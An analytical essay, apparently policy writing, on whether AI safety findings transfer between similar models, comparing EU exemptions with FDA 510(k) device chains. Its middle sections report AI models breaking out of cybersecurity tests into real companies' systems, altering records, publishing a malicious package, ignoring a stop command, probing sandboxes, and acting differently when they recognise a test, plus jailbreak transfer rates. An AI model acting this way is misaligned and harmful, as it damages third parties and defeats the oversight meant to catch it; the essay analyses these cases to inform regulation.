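The most serious objection to the EU's method is that its lightweight benchmarks, which are mostly automated sets of questions or tasks, are better at measuring what a model can do than what it tends to do. Under the code, a new model qualifies if its scores are no higher than the reference model's, which makes sense when a high score means more ability to cause harm. But on a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests, a high score is good, so the condition, read literally, would let a model qualify because it had become worse at refusing.

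The drafters presumably had abilities in mind, and relied on the condition about known differences to cover tendencies and safeguards. But a developer who hasn't looked for differences won't know of any. In the fine-tuning experiments, general ability scores did not reliably indicate that refusals had changed.

The code has some protection against this. The developer must run the benchmarks under the same measure as its other evaluations. That measure covers tendencies as well as abilities, includes open-ended testing, and requires precautions against models that underperform on purpose. A conscientious developer would notice a large drop in refusals, but the code doesn't require any specific benchmarks, so a less conscientious developer could choose ones on which its two models look alike.

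The remedy is to ask for different evidence for different findings. The current method works fairly well for abilities, because if B is a smaller model from the same family as A and scores lower on every test, A's favourable results probably hold for B. For refusals and filters, the developer should test the new version directly and show that it does no worse than the reference. This would take little of the evaluators' time, since automated refusal tests can be run on hundreds of models. The developer should also try every attack known to have worked on the reference, because the weaknesses those attacks exploit are the ones the new model is most likely to have inherited.

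Even then, a comparison can include only the faults that somebody has already found. For undiscovered faults, the developer is assuming that the two models fail in the same ways, so that an expert who found nothing wrong with A would have found nothing wrong with B either.

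## How often similar models share a failure

Finding no problems in model A tells testers something about model B only if the two models tend to share failures. Defenders of individual testing assume that this tendency is weak, while the EU's exemptions for similar models rest on the assumption that it is strong. Researchers have measured it fairly well for mistakes on exam-style questions, but much less well for dangerous behaviour.

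### From one model's result to another's chances

Let p be the share of comparable models that have some fault. Before anyone tests model A or model B, the chance that B has the fault is p. Let r be the correlation between A having the fault and B having it, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the models always either both have it or both lack it.

- If A has the fault, B's chance rises to p + r(1 − p).
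- If A lacks the fault, B's chance falls to p(1 − r).

With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, B has a 0.6 chance of having the fault if A has it and a 0.1 chance if A doesn't. The share of pairs in which both models have the fault is p² + rp(1 − p), where the first term is what chance alone would produce and the second is the effect of the correlation. Out of 100 pairs, both models have the fault in 12, only A has it in 8, only B has it in 8, and neither has it in 72. B therefore has the fault in 12 of the 20 pairs where A has it, and in 8 of the 80 where A doesn't.

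Subtracting the second formula from the first leaves r, so the correlation is the difference between B's chance of being faulty when A is faulty and its chance when A is sound. How much either finding about A changes the estimate for B also depends on how common the fault is.

| Share of models with the fault (p) | Correlation (r) | B's chance if A has the fault | B's chance if A lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
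| 2% | 0.5 | 51% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 28% | 18% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 60% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.9 | 92% | 2% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 95% | 45% |

When a fault is rare, finding it in A makes it much more likely that B has it too, while not finding it in A barely changes the odds for B. The reverse is true when a fault is very common. Narrow jailbreaks belong in the last row because almost every model has some, so finding one in Fable 5 gave officials little new information about any other model.

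The formulas assume that testers know whether A has the fault, but tests can miss faults. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, a clean result from a perfect test of A would lower B's chance of having the fault from 20% to 10%. If the test catches the fault in only half of the models that have it, B's chance falls only to about 16%. A clean result for A is weaker evidence about B both because the test is imperfect and because the models are only partly alike. Only the second reason applies when somebody has demonstrated the fault in A.

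### Shared mistakes on ordinary tests

Finding r is the hard part. The largest studies measure something close to it on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

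On the leaderboard with 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. Pairs of models actually did so 60% of the time. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong answers, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Both figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so neither is r. But a regulator wants to know how often B goes wrong when A does. Two models could choose the same wrong answer every time they were both wrong and still rarely be wrong on the same questions.

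The study is more useful as evidence of which models resemble each other. Having the same developer raised the rate of matching wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller. Sharing a basic architecture, which the team could check only on the larger leaderboard, added 7.6 points. More accurate models also matched more often. On the smaller leaderboard, where accuracy had a far larger effect than developer, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often. The best models from rival companies therefore have more mistakes in common than their separate origins suggest. In the hypothetical case, D may resemble A partly because both are highly accurate.

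Some pairs matched so closely that ability is unlikely to explain it. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of them a version with vision added, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. An older Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of theirs, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. That figure would give a regulator good reason to ask both companies whether the models are related.

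Shared mistakes can also distort test results. When the team used one model to mark the answers of others, it gave weaker models better marks than they deserved, and in some cases it inflated the marks of models from its own company especially. It marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Many automated safety tests also use a model as the judge. If the judge and the model under test share a blind spot, the test will produce a favourable finding that is wrong for both.

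In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better way to judge how similar models are than comparing their developers or architectures. They collected about 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and used a file-compression program to estimate how many patterns the models' writing shared. If two models write alike, their answers compressed together take up little more space than one model's answers compressed alone. Tieman and Markou then checked which models made the same mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks.

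On all ten benchmarks, models that wrote less alike shared fewer mistakes. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. The overall relationship was modest, with a rank correlation of about −0.22 after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning. Still, a regulator could measure writing similarity without access to anyone's weights. After a fault in A, it could reasonably use the results to decide which rivals' models to test first, but not to exempt any of them, because even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than expected by chance.

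### Alike compared with what?

All of these figures depend on how often unrelated models would be expected to fail the same questions by chance. Suppose half the questions in a test are hard, and two unrelated models each fail 40% of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each fails 20% of the whole test. But if one model fails a question, the question must be hard, so the other's chance of failing it is 40%. Ignoring difficulty would therefore give a correlation of 0.25 between the two models' failures, even though the models are unrelated.

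Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, made this objection using data from the same two leaderboards. (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.) Once they allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

That does not prove that the models are independent, because the team had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model shares a weakness, the questions that expose it just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models implausibly seemed unrelated. Their resemblance appeared only as the team added models from other companies for comparison. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of right and wrong answers look like independence.

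The choice of measure can also exaggerate how much models share. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro suggests overlapping training data and similar architecture and training on human feedback as possible causes. But the error was the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome was the same for all three models. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared only a lack of information. The finding that all three models leaned towards predicting "yes" is better evidence of a common bias.

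A regulator needs to know why similar models share a failure, but doesn't need to settle the whole dispute. If A failed because the task is hard for any model, B will probably fail too, and so will a rival that resembles neither. In that case the finding is a reason to test the whole class, and the resemblance between A and B is irrelevant. A regulator has reason to treat similar models differently from the rest only if they Share failures more often than the difficulty of the task explains.

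Shared wrong answers on exams are weak evidence that models will also share dangerous behavior. A wrong answer to a law question usually shows that a model lacks some knowledge or skill, while breaking into a company's database takes a lot of skill and a willingness to use it that way. Models learn facts from much the same internet text, but each developer makes its own choices about how to train a model to behave. Two models can also make the same mistake more easily on an exam question with a handful of wrong answers than on an agent task, where each could go wrong at any of several thousand steps.

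### The break-ins of 2026

Models from several developers went wrong in similar ways in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated cybersecurity test and entered Hugging Face's systems. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations, and the company later found a fourth case. Meta and Google confirmed break-ins by their models in August and September.

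The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google began the same way. An outside firm had set a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The exercise should have been cut off from the internet, but a configuration error left it connected. Irregular was the firm in the three cases that Anthropic first reported. According to CTV News and Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, it was also the firm in the Meta and Google cases.

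What the models did next varied:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It noted in its reasoning that the company was real, carried on, and downloaded and altered users' records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had reasoned that on the real internet this would be an attack, then talked itself into the view that it was in a simulation.
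- **An internal Anthropic research model** broke into a company's application, concluded that its target was real, and stopped.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to abandon it eight times. The command to stop did not work, and the model went on to take over a stranger's machine.
- **Google's Gemini** entered three companies' systems, using passwords it found in public code or guessed. Google says that it took no information and "acted appropriately".
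- **Meta's Muse Spark 1.1** entered a company's systems and changed them, according to Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*.

The tests all involved an instruction to attack, an open connection and weakly protected targets nearby. Those conditions could produce a cluster of break-ins even if the models differed a good deal, so the break-ins don't establish that models from every large developer have the same dangerous tendency. The list also leaves out any model that reached the open internet and did no harm, so it can't show how often models misbehave in this situation.

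OpenAI's case is harder to blame on a careless tester. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, while the models at Anthropic and Meta used a connection that was already open. A press report quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, links Irregular to incidents at OpenAI too, but a shared testing firm would not explain why a model searched for a way out.

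These cases do show a widely shared ability. Models from three developers got into real companies' systems from an ordinary open connection, and most of the methods Anthropic and Google described were basic.

### One cause or several?

In July, Anthropic judged its own incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it had concluded that the models were also at fault. It identified recklessness in pursuit of a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

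Where the finding applies depends on which diagnosis is right. If the set-up was to blame, the finding applies to every test in that environment and reveals little about the models, but if Mythos 5's tendencies were to blame, it applies to any model that shares them. A regulator who had acted on the July report would have applied the finding to the wrong group.

In the July report, Anthropic also noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped by itself. This was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but Anthropic cautioned that three incidents could not establish that. The caution was justified, because when Anthropic reran the research model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5% of the time.

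The reruns also showed that similar misconduct can have different causes. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real but assumed it had permission. In the unaltered transcript, it engaged with the real site in about 69% of reruns. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced that to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. For Mythos 5, stronger hints that its surroundings were real made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clearer rules about permission would probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but they might not have stopped Mythos 5, which could have treated the rules as part of the simulation.

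### How much versions of one model differ

Anthropic then put eight of its models through simulated versions of the incidents. In the first scenario, the models could complete a capture-the-flag exercise only by going outside its limits. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. This scenario also covered conduct seen in a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. In the second scenario, the models could not finish ordinary programming tasks without testing the boundaries of their sandbox, the sealed-off environment they worked in.

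| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These models come from one developer and probably have much in common, yet their rates in the first scenario range from 12% to 82%. Applying Opus 4.7's result to Mythos 5 would have underestimated its rate almost fourfold. Models with similar names did not always have similar rates either, since Mythos 5.1 is much closer to Opus 5 than to Mythos 5 in both columns.

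The two kinds of recklessness did not go together either. The models' rankings in the two columns have a correlation of zero. Opus 4.6 has the second-lowest rate of harmful action in the hacking exercise but tried to leave its sandbox in more than half of the runs. With only eight models this could be chance, but it suggests that even for a single model, a finding may not carry over from one type of task to another.

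Anthropic advises against relying on the exact order of the models, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the results depend on its methods. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly concluded that some part of its surroundings was fake. The rates may therefore be higher or lower than in real use, but the gap between Mythos 5 and the others is too large to dismiss.

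The table also shows a weakness in the calculation with p and r, which treats a fault as either present or absent. All eight models have the fault if any harmful action counts, but only Mythos 5 has it if the threshold is half of all runs. Whether two models share a failure therefore depends on the threshold, which a regulator has to choose before asking how far the finding applies.

OpenAI reports an even sharper change between versions. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test of whether a model given an impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did, according to OpenAI. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

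Part of that improvement may not be real. The newsletter Transformer reports that references to being tested appeared much more often in Astra's written reasoning than in Sol's. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this limited what its tests of Astra could show. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so a good result is weaker evidence about Astra, and weaker still about similar models.

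All four generations of Google's openly available Gemma models could be made to give harmful answers, but the wordings that worked were mostly different for each. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) reports that attacks designed for each generation succeeded 21.3% of the time on the first, 19.0% on the second, 33.7% on the third and 12.3% on the fourth, so newer models were not always safer. With three trials per model, these differences are not statistically significant, although every trial of the third generation came out worse than every trial of the second or fourth. Attacks designed for one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time.

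### Which causes spread a fault

Anthropic's tests suggest that testers can find out how far a failure extends by changing one thing at a time. They can run the same model in a different set-up and a different model in the same set-up. A failure that recurs only with the same model probably comes from its weights or instructions, while one that recurs only in the same set-up probably comes from the test.

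Mythos 5 has been through something like the first of these checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access. Irregular's configuration error therefore can't fully explain Mythos 5's conduct, though it may explain more of Gemini's.

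When a failure comes from a model's weights, every model with those weights shares it until further training changes them. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so it very probably shares Mythos 5's tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence. But Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, so we can't conclude that Fable 5 would have done the same harm.

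A training method can produce the same fault in models that share no weights. In Anthropic's simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight models in the table attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on tasks where cheating was rewarded attacked in 38% of runs. This result comes from only one model in one simulation, but it gives any developer whose training tasks allow cheating a reason to run the same test, even if its model is unrelated to OpenAI's.

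Shared training data, including data obtained by distillation, is also a plausible cause of shared failures, but it is hard to trace even from inside a company. Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not find a single root cause. An outside regulator will often have to act without knowing the cause.

Other causes affect only one model. Chance in training can give two copies different faults, as the experiments on fine-tuned derivatives showed. A gap in one company's filter doesn't affect a rival that built its filter differently. A developer can also repair a fault in the next version, as OpenAI seems to have done with Astra, though the original finding still applies to the old version for as long as anyone uses it.

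### Which findings to carry over

The case for applying a finding to other models is strongest when the finding is about a dangerous ability. All eight models in Anthropic's June comparison reproduced the exploit that took Fable 5 offline, and the break-ins during tests involved models from four developers. If one model can do something dangerous, a regulator should presume that models of equal or greater general ability can do it too, unless their developers show otherwise.

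A dangerous tendency in one model justifies testing other models for it, but not restricting them. If officials had presumed after the PyPI incident that other Claude models were as reckless as Mythos 5, they would have been wrong about all seven others in the hacking exercise. The next-highest rate was 39%, though the same test would have found some harmful conduct in every model. Officials should order tests of the developer's other models and of rivals' models with similar training methods, since both could plausibly share the cause.

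Good results from tests of a model's tendencies should not be applied to any other version, even the next one from the same developer. Claude models differ too much from each other, and a test may miss a fault in the original model if that model can recognise that it is being tested.

If known attacks fail on a related model, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Attacks that worked on one generation of Gemma rarely worked on another, but new attacks succeeded far more often. A developer that tests a new model only with old jailbreaks could easily conclude that it is safer when its weak points have merely changed.

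A fault in a test set-up can affect every test that uses it. An evaluator that discovers an exercise had an open internet connection should recheck every result from that environment, including the reassuring ones. One model may have scored well only by looking up the answer online, and another may have the skill but scored poorly because it spent its time on the wrong target.

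## What chains of equivalence did in medical devices

Since 1976, American law has let companies sell a new medical device because it is similar to a predicate, an older device already on the market. Some of the resulting chains of predicates span decades, and researchers have traced several of them and counted the devices that companies later recalled.

### The legal test

Every applicant must show that the new device has the same intended use as its predicate. If the two also have the same technological characteristics, they are substantially equivalent. If the technology differs, the applicant must also show that the differences do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, according to FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023). Only a significant change in materials, design, energy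 source or another feature counts as a technological difference.

A company that copies a rival's steel bone screw, using the same steel and design, can rely on the similarity. If the company switches to a new alloy, the FDA may ask for strength tests, but the agency must by statute request only what it needs and consider the least burdensome way of getting it.

The standard is relative either way. If one in eight patients with the old device needs a second operation, a new device with the same failure rate is as safe as its predicate.

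A predicate can be a device that was legally on sale before 28 May 1976, one that the FDA has moved to a lower risk class, or one that was itself cleared through 510(k). The statute excludes a predicate only if the FDA took it off the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. Companies start most recalls themselves, so a recalled device usually remains eligible. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) quotes the head of the FDA's device centre as saying in 2012 that the law obliged his staff to accept such predicates.

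### Why Congress created it

Before 1976, a company could sell a medical device in the United States without proving that it was safe. A law passed that year required proof for the riskiest kinds, but hospitals were already using many of them. According to the US Supreme Court in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a pacemaker, Congress let existing devices stay on sale until the FDA had reviewed them, and let companies sell a new device on the same terms if it was substantially equivalent to an existing one.

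Louisiana State University's law school attributes the second concession to pressure from manufacturers. A full application can take 1,000 hours to prepare and require years of clinical studies. But fairness was also an argument for the concession, because without it the companies already selling pacemakers would have had the market to themselves while newcomers ran their trials.

O'Reilly (2019) recalls in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* that he and the law's other drafters wanted to avoid the cost and complexity of drug approval and intended substantial equivalence as a temporary bridge. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for moving the remaining Class III devices to full approval, but Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) found in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* that 19 types of Class III device could still use 510(k) in December 2012.

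### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

One of those types was the metal-on-metal hip, an artificial joint in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared one such hip, the DePuy ASR XL, on 2 July 2008, 86 days after receiving the application. Innolitics' *DePuy ASR XL Modular Acetabular Cup System* reproduces the company's summary, which contains no clinical data and presents the product as more sizes of an existing cup. The summary lists seven predicates, although Kim counts six. Innolitics' *DePuy ASR 300 Acetabular Cup System* and *K040627* list the predicates of two of those seven.

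| Device | FDA clearance | Predicates it cited |
|---|---|---|
| ASR XL | July 2008 | ASR cup, ASR 300 cup, Wright Medical Transcend hip, Ultima heads and sleeves, another sleeve and two hip stems |
| ASR 300 cup | January 2008 | ASR cup, Pinnacle cup, a porous-coated cup with a 1982 file number |
| ASR cup | August 2005 | Pinnacle metal-on-metal cups, Wright Medical Transcend hip, Ultima heads and sleeves |
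| Many earlier devices | | |
| McKee-Farrar, Ring and Sivash hips | None (on sale before 1976) | None |

Ardaugh and colleagues traced the chain back more than five decades through 95 devices, ending with the three hips in the last row. RAPS reports that the makers of these hips had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips.

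The ASR XL cited seven predicates, but they were not all independent reasons to think it was safe. The ASR 300 cup relied on the ASR cup, which relied on the Transcend hip and the Ultima parts, and the ASR XL cited all four.

Ardaugh and colleagues also found what they call a split predicate. The ASR XL resembled earlier devices in its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and (roughly) its large ball, but no earlier device had combined all three. DePuy's summary suggests that the ASR cup of 2005 already had much of this combination. If so, a combination that nobody had tested in a clinical trial became an ordinary predicate for the next product three years later.

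In September 2008, two months after the American clearance, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons had to replace or repair the ASR XL at a high rate. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales estimated that about 13% of ASR XL patients needed such surgery within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the hip in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide in August 2010. About 93,000 patients had received some type of ASR hip, according to *Living with a recalled implant*.

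The registries found the fault by counting repeat operations on people who had this particular hip. Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have found it too, since the difference appeared in the Australian data after nine months. None of the paper comparisons of designs in the chain had revealed it.

### From hernia mesh to pelvic mesh

Surgical mesh shows how one product can support many later ones. The ProteGen sling, a mesh for the pelvic floor, reached the market by comparison with Mersilene, a polyester mesh. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* notes that Mersilene was developed by its maker for hernias and had not been tested in the pelvic floor. *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants* describes the complications that led to ProteGen's withdrawal, including the mesh eroding into the vagina in 10% of cases. By the time ProteGen was withdrawn, several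 other pelvic meshes had relied on its clearance.

The condition about intended use didn't make this difficult, though it should have, presumably because both products reinforce weak tissue and their use is the same when described that broadly. The more broadly officials describe a use, the less protection the condition gives.

Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, examined all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. For the 74 whose predicates were on record, the median number of ancestors was 33, over an average of seven generations. They traced 52 of the 74 back to meshes on sale before 1976 but could not trace the rest because records were missing. Eleven meshes each had more than 100 descendants, including Mersilene with 183, and the FDA's public files contained no clinical data for any of the eleven.

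The new meshes directly cited predicates that had entered the market only about four and a half years earlier. A reader of one of these applications would have seen a comparison with a fairly modern product, and no sign that the chain went back to the 1970s or earlier.

Three of the 400 predicates in the network were later recalled for flaws in their design or materials. By then they had been on sale for three to five years and had 24, 13 and 10 descendants. Twelve of the 74 new meshes (16%) descended from at least one of them, usually about three generations back. Zargar and Carr could not tell from the records whether any of the twelve had inherited a flaw. A later mesh may have used a different material or corrected the problem.

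### AI devices with predicates that had no AI

In 2020, the FDA cleared WRDensity, software that uses AI to assess breast density from medical images. Kim traced its predicates back to 1991, as far as the FDA's records went, and found a mixture of AI products and older products without AI. Kim calls this pattern extremely common among AI-enabled devices, 96% of which were cleared through 510(k).

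At some point in WRDensity's chain, a maker compared software that had learned from examples with a product that had not. That looks like a significant change of design, so the FDA should have asked whether it raised different questions of safety. It very likely did, because a reviewer has to ask whether learned software will work on patients unlike those in its training data, a question that hardly arises for a program that only adjusts an image's brightness. Kim finds it unclear what standard the FDA applies here.

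Such a comparison can still be sound if someone measures the results. Whatever the predicate was, a company can check breast density software against radiologists' readings of the same images, and the FDA can ask for that. But Kim cites a 2024 study in which only 3% of AI devices had a disclosed clinical trial. That figure excludes less formal tests and undisclosed trials.

The FDA could also set "special controls", which are extra requirements for a whole category of Class II devices. These could require every new product in a category to pass the same test, however long its predicate chain. Kim found no controls relevant to AI in the five largest categories of AI device, which contain nearly half of all AI devices.

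Recalls of AI devices have been fairly rare so far. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled, half of those within 1.2 years of authorisation. Many of the devices were new, so the share eventually recalled will be higher. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that most of the recalls involved devices without clinical validation, and suggests that clearances should expire unless the company supplies confirming data.

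### Does a recalled predicate predict a recall?

The hip and mesh cases show that chains of equivalence can let a bad product reach the market, but they don't show how often this happens. Two studies published in the medical journal *JAMA* in January 2023 looked for a general pattern.

*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) examined 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018, using a program to extract the predicates from their filings. Of these devices, 4,007 (11.4%) had a Class I or Class II recall by the end of 2020. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls had a recall probability 9.3 percentage points higher than devices that cited none, an increase equal to 81% of the average recall probability. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 15.8 points.

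Only 0.8% of the devices, about 280, had that many recalled predicates. Even if the predicates caused the whole difference, they would account for about 26 of the 4,007 recalls. A ban on such applications would have barely changed the overall recall rate.

Two other associations were weaker. Devices with more predicates had more recalls, which fits the concern about split predicates. Devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls. The University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* suggests that problems with a newer predicate may not have come to light yet. It adds that companies do not have to tell the FDA when a predicate they cite is under recall.

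Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied the 156 devices from the 510(k) route that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127, and 56 of these (44.1%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, a trade press report, applies the 44% to all 156 devices, but the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 54%, depending on the 29 whose predicates are unknown.

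That share means little without a comparison, because it is based only on devices that had already failed. Kadakia and colleagues therefore also started from predicates with Class I recalls and compared the devices that relied on them with matched controls. The devices with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

This is a strong association, but most devices with a recalled predicate never have a Class I recall. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 0.9% of 510(k) devices have a Class I recall within nine years. If that were the rate among the controls, the rate for devices with a recalled predicate would be about 6%. That would give a regulator good reason to examine such a device more closely, but very little reason to withdraw it.

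Counting only Class I recalls also misses some serious failures. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR XL Acetabular Cup System* (2011) lists the hip recall as Class II, so Kadakia's study would not have counted the best-known failure of the 510(k) system even if it had happened in the years the study covered.

Neither study shows why the recalls cluster. A new device may inherit a design flaw from its predicate. But companies often cite their own earlier products, so a badly run factory could produce both the faulty predicate and its faulty successor. Some kinds of product may also be harder to make safely. If the factory is the cause, switching to a predicate with a clean record would improve a company's application without making the device safer.

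Schmitt also interviewed Eric Henry, an adviser on device regulation at the law firm King & Spalding, who doubted that the studies discredited the system. He said companies often correct a fault and keep selling the product, and the correction counts as a recall. He also said a predicate may have been sound when the applicant cited it and become faulty after a later change. His first point applies mainly to minor recalls. The second is a reason to check the dates and causes of recalls before blaming the predicate.

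The FDA's own reply was less convincing. In the National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, the agency compares fewer than 150 recalls over five years with more than 120,000 devices that have gone through 510(k). But at the rate Dubin and colleagues report, 120,000 clearances would take about four decades.

### Fully approved devices have more recalls

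Dubin and colleagues followed every device that entered the market through 510(k) or full approval from 2008 to 2017, until the end of 2019. They found that 510(k) devices were recalled less often than fully approved ones. They had expected the opposite, which is what we would see if comparison with a predicate were simply a worse check than full approval.

| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
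| Number of devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Estimated recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

At any given time, a device with premarket approval was 2.7 times as likely as a 510(k) device to have its first recall, and 7.3 times as likely to have its first Class I recall. Earlier studies had blamed the 510(k) pathway because most recalled devices came through it. In Dubin's data, 97% of recalled devices came through 510(k), but so did 99% of all devices.

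Part of the gap comes from how the FDA counts devices. When a company significantly changes a 510(k) device, it files again and the FDA adds a new entry to the database. Changes to an approved device are recorded as supplements to the original entry, and a typical device can accumulate dozens. A recall caused by the twentieth change still counts against the original, so one approved "device" may be a long series of versions with more chances to be recalled. Comparisons of AI models' safety records would have the same problem if one company gave every update a new name and another kept the old name.

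The main explanation is risk. The FDA requires full approval for a pacemaker because a fault could kill the patient, and a fault in a pacemaker is also more likely to lead to a recall than a fault in a powered wheelchair. Approved devices also often have to undergo further studies after they go on sale, so their faults are more likely to be found. Dubin's figures don't show what would have happened if the same pacemaker had gone through 510(k), or the wheelchair through full approval.

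A newer study shows that risk matters even among fully approved devices. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes the research, which Maryam Mooghali of Yale and colleagues published in *JAMA* in August. Of 193 high-risk therapeutic devices approved from 2014 to 2023, 68 (35.2%) had a serious recall by July 2025. Class I recalls affected 23.3% of the devices that support or sustain life and 4.5% of the others, although all had passed the same kind of review.

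The same research gives reason not to expect too much of full approval. The median time to a recall was 2.6 years, while the main studies behind the approvals had followed patients for a median of six to nine months. Few features of a device or its evidence predicted whether it would fail. Rita Redberg, who helped trace the ASR hip, also points out in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that full approval doesn't always involve a randomised trial.

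These results don't contradict the two studies from 2023, which compared 510(k) devices with one another. A recalled predicate can be a warning sign within 510(k) even if the route as a whole handles safer products. 510(k) may be the right route for most of those products, and Shapiro (2014) defends it on that basis in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*. Dubin's figures support his argument. The FDA approved an average of 31 devices a year in that study and cleared 2,825 through 510(k). Many of the cleared devices are no more dangerous than a wheelchair, and the FDA would need a far larger staff to give all of them a full review.

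### The FDA's unfinished advice

The FDA has tried to improve the choice of predicates without changing the law. In 2018 it proposed publishing a list of devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old. After public comments, it dropped the focus on age. It reasoned that an old implant may have a long record of safe use, whereas a recent predicate is often better for software because security has advanced.

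Its draft of September 2023 instead recommends that companies choose a predicate that:

- got its clearance on the basis of well-established test methods;
- has continued to perform safely, judging by the FDA's databases of injuries and malfunctions;
- has no unresolved safety problem related to its design or use;
- has had no recall related to its design.

If several infusion pumps could serve as predicates and one has a history of battery failures that injured people, a company should choose another. If there is no better candidate, the company should explain how the new pump avoids the problem.

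That last request may be the most useful part of the draft, because it concerns the new device itself. The draft's advice is not binding, and the rest of it covers only the predicate a company cites directly, whereas the recalled ancestors in the mesh study were usually about three generations back. It also would have done little about the ASR XL, because the makers of its oldest ancestors had discontinued them long before the FDA's recall database begins in 2002, and DePuy's own recalls came after the clearance.

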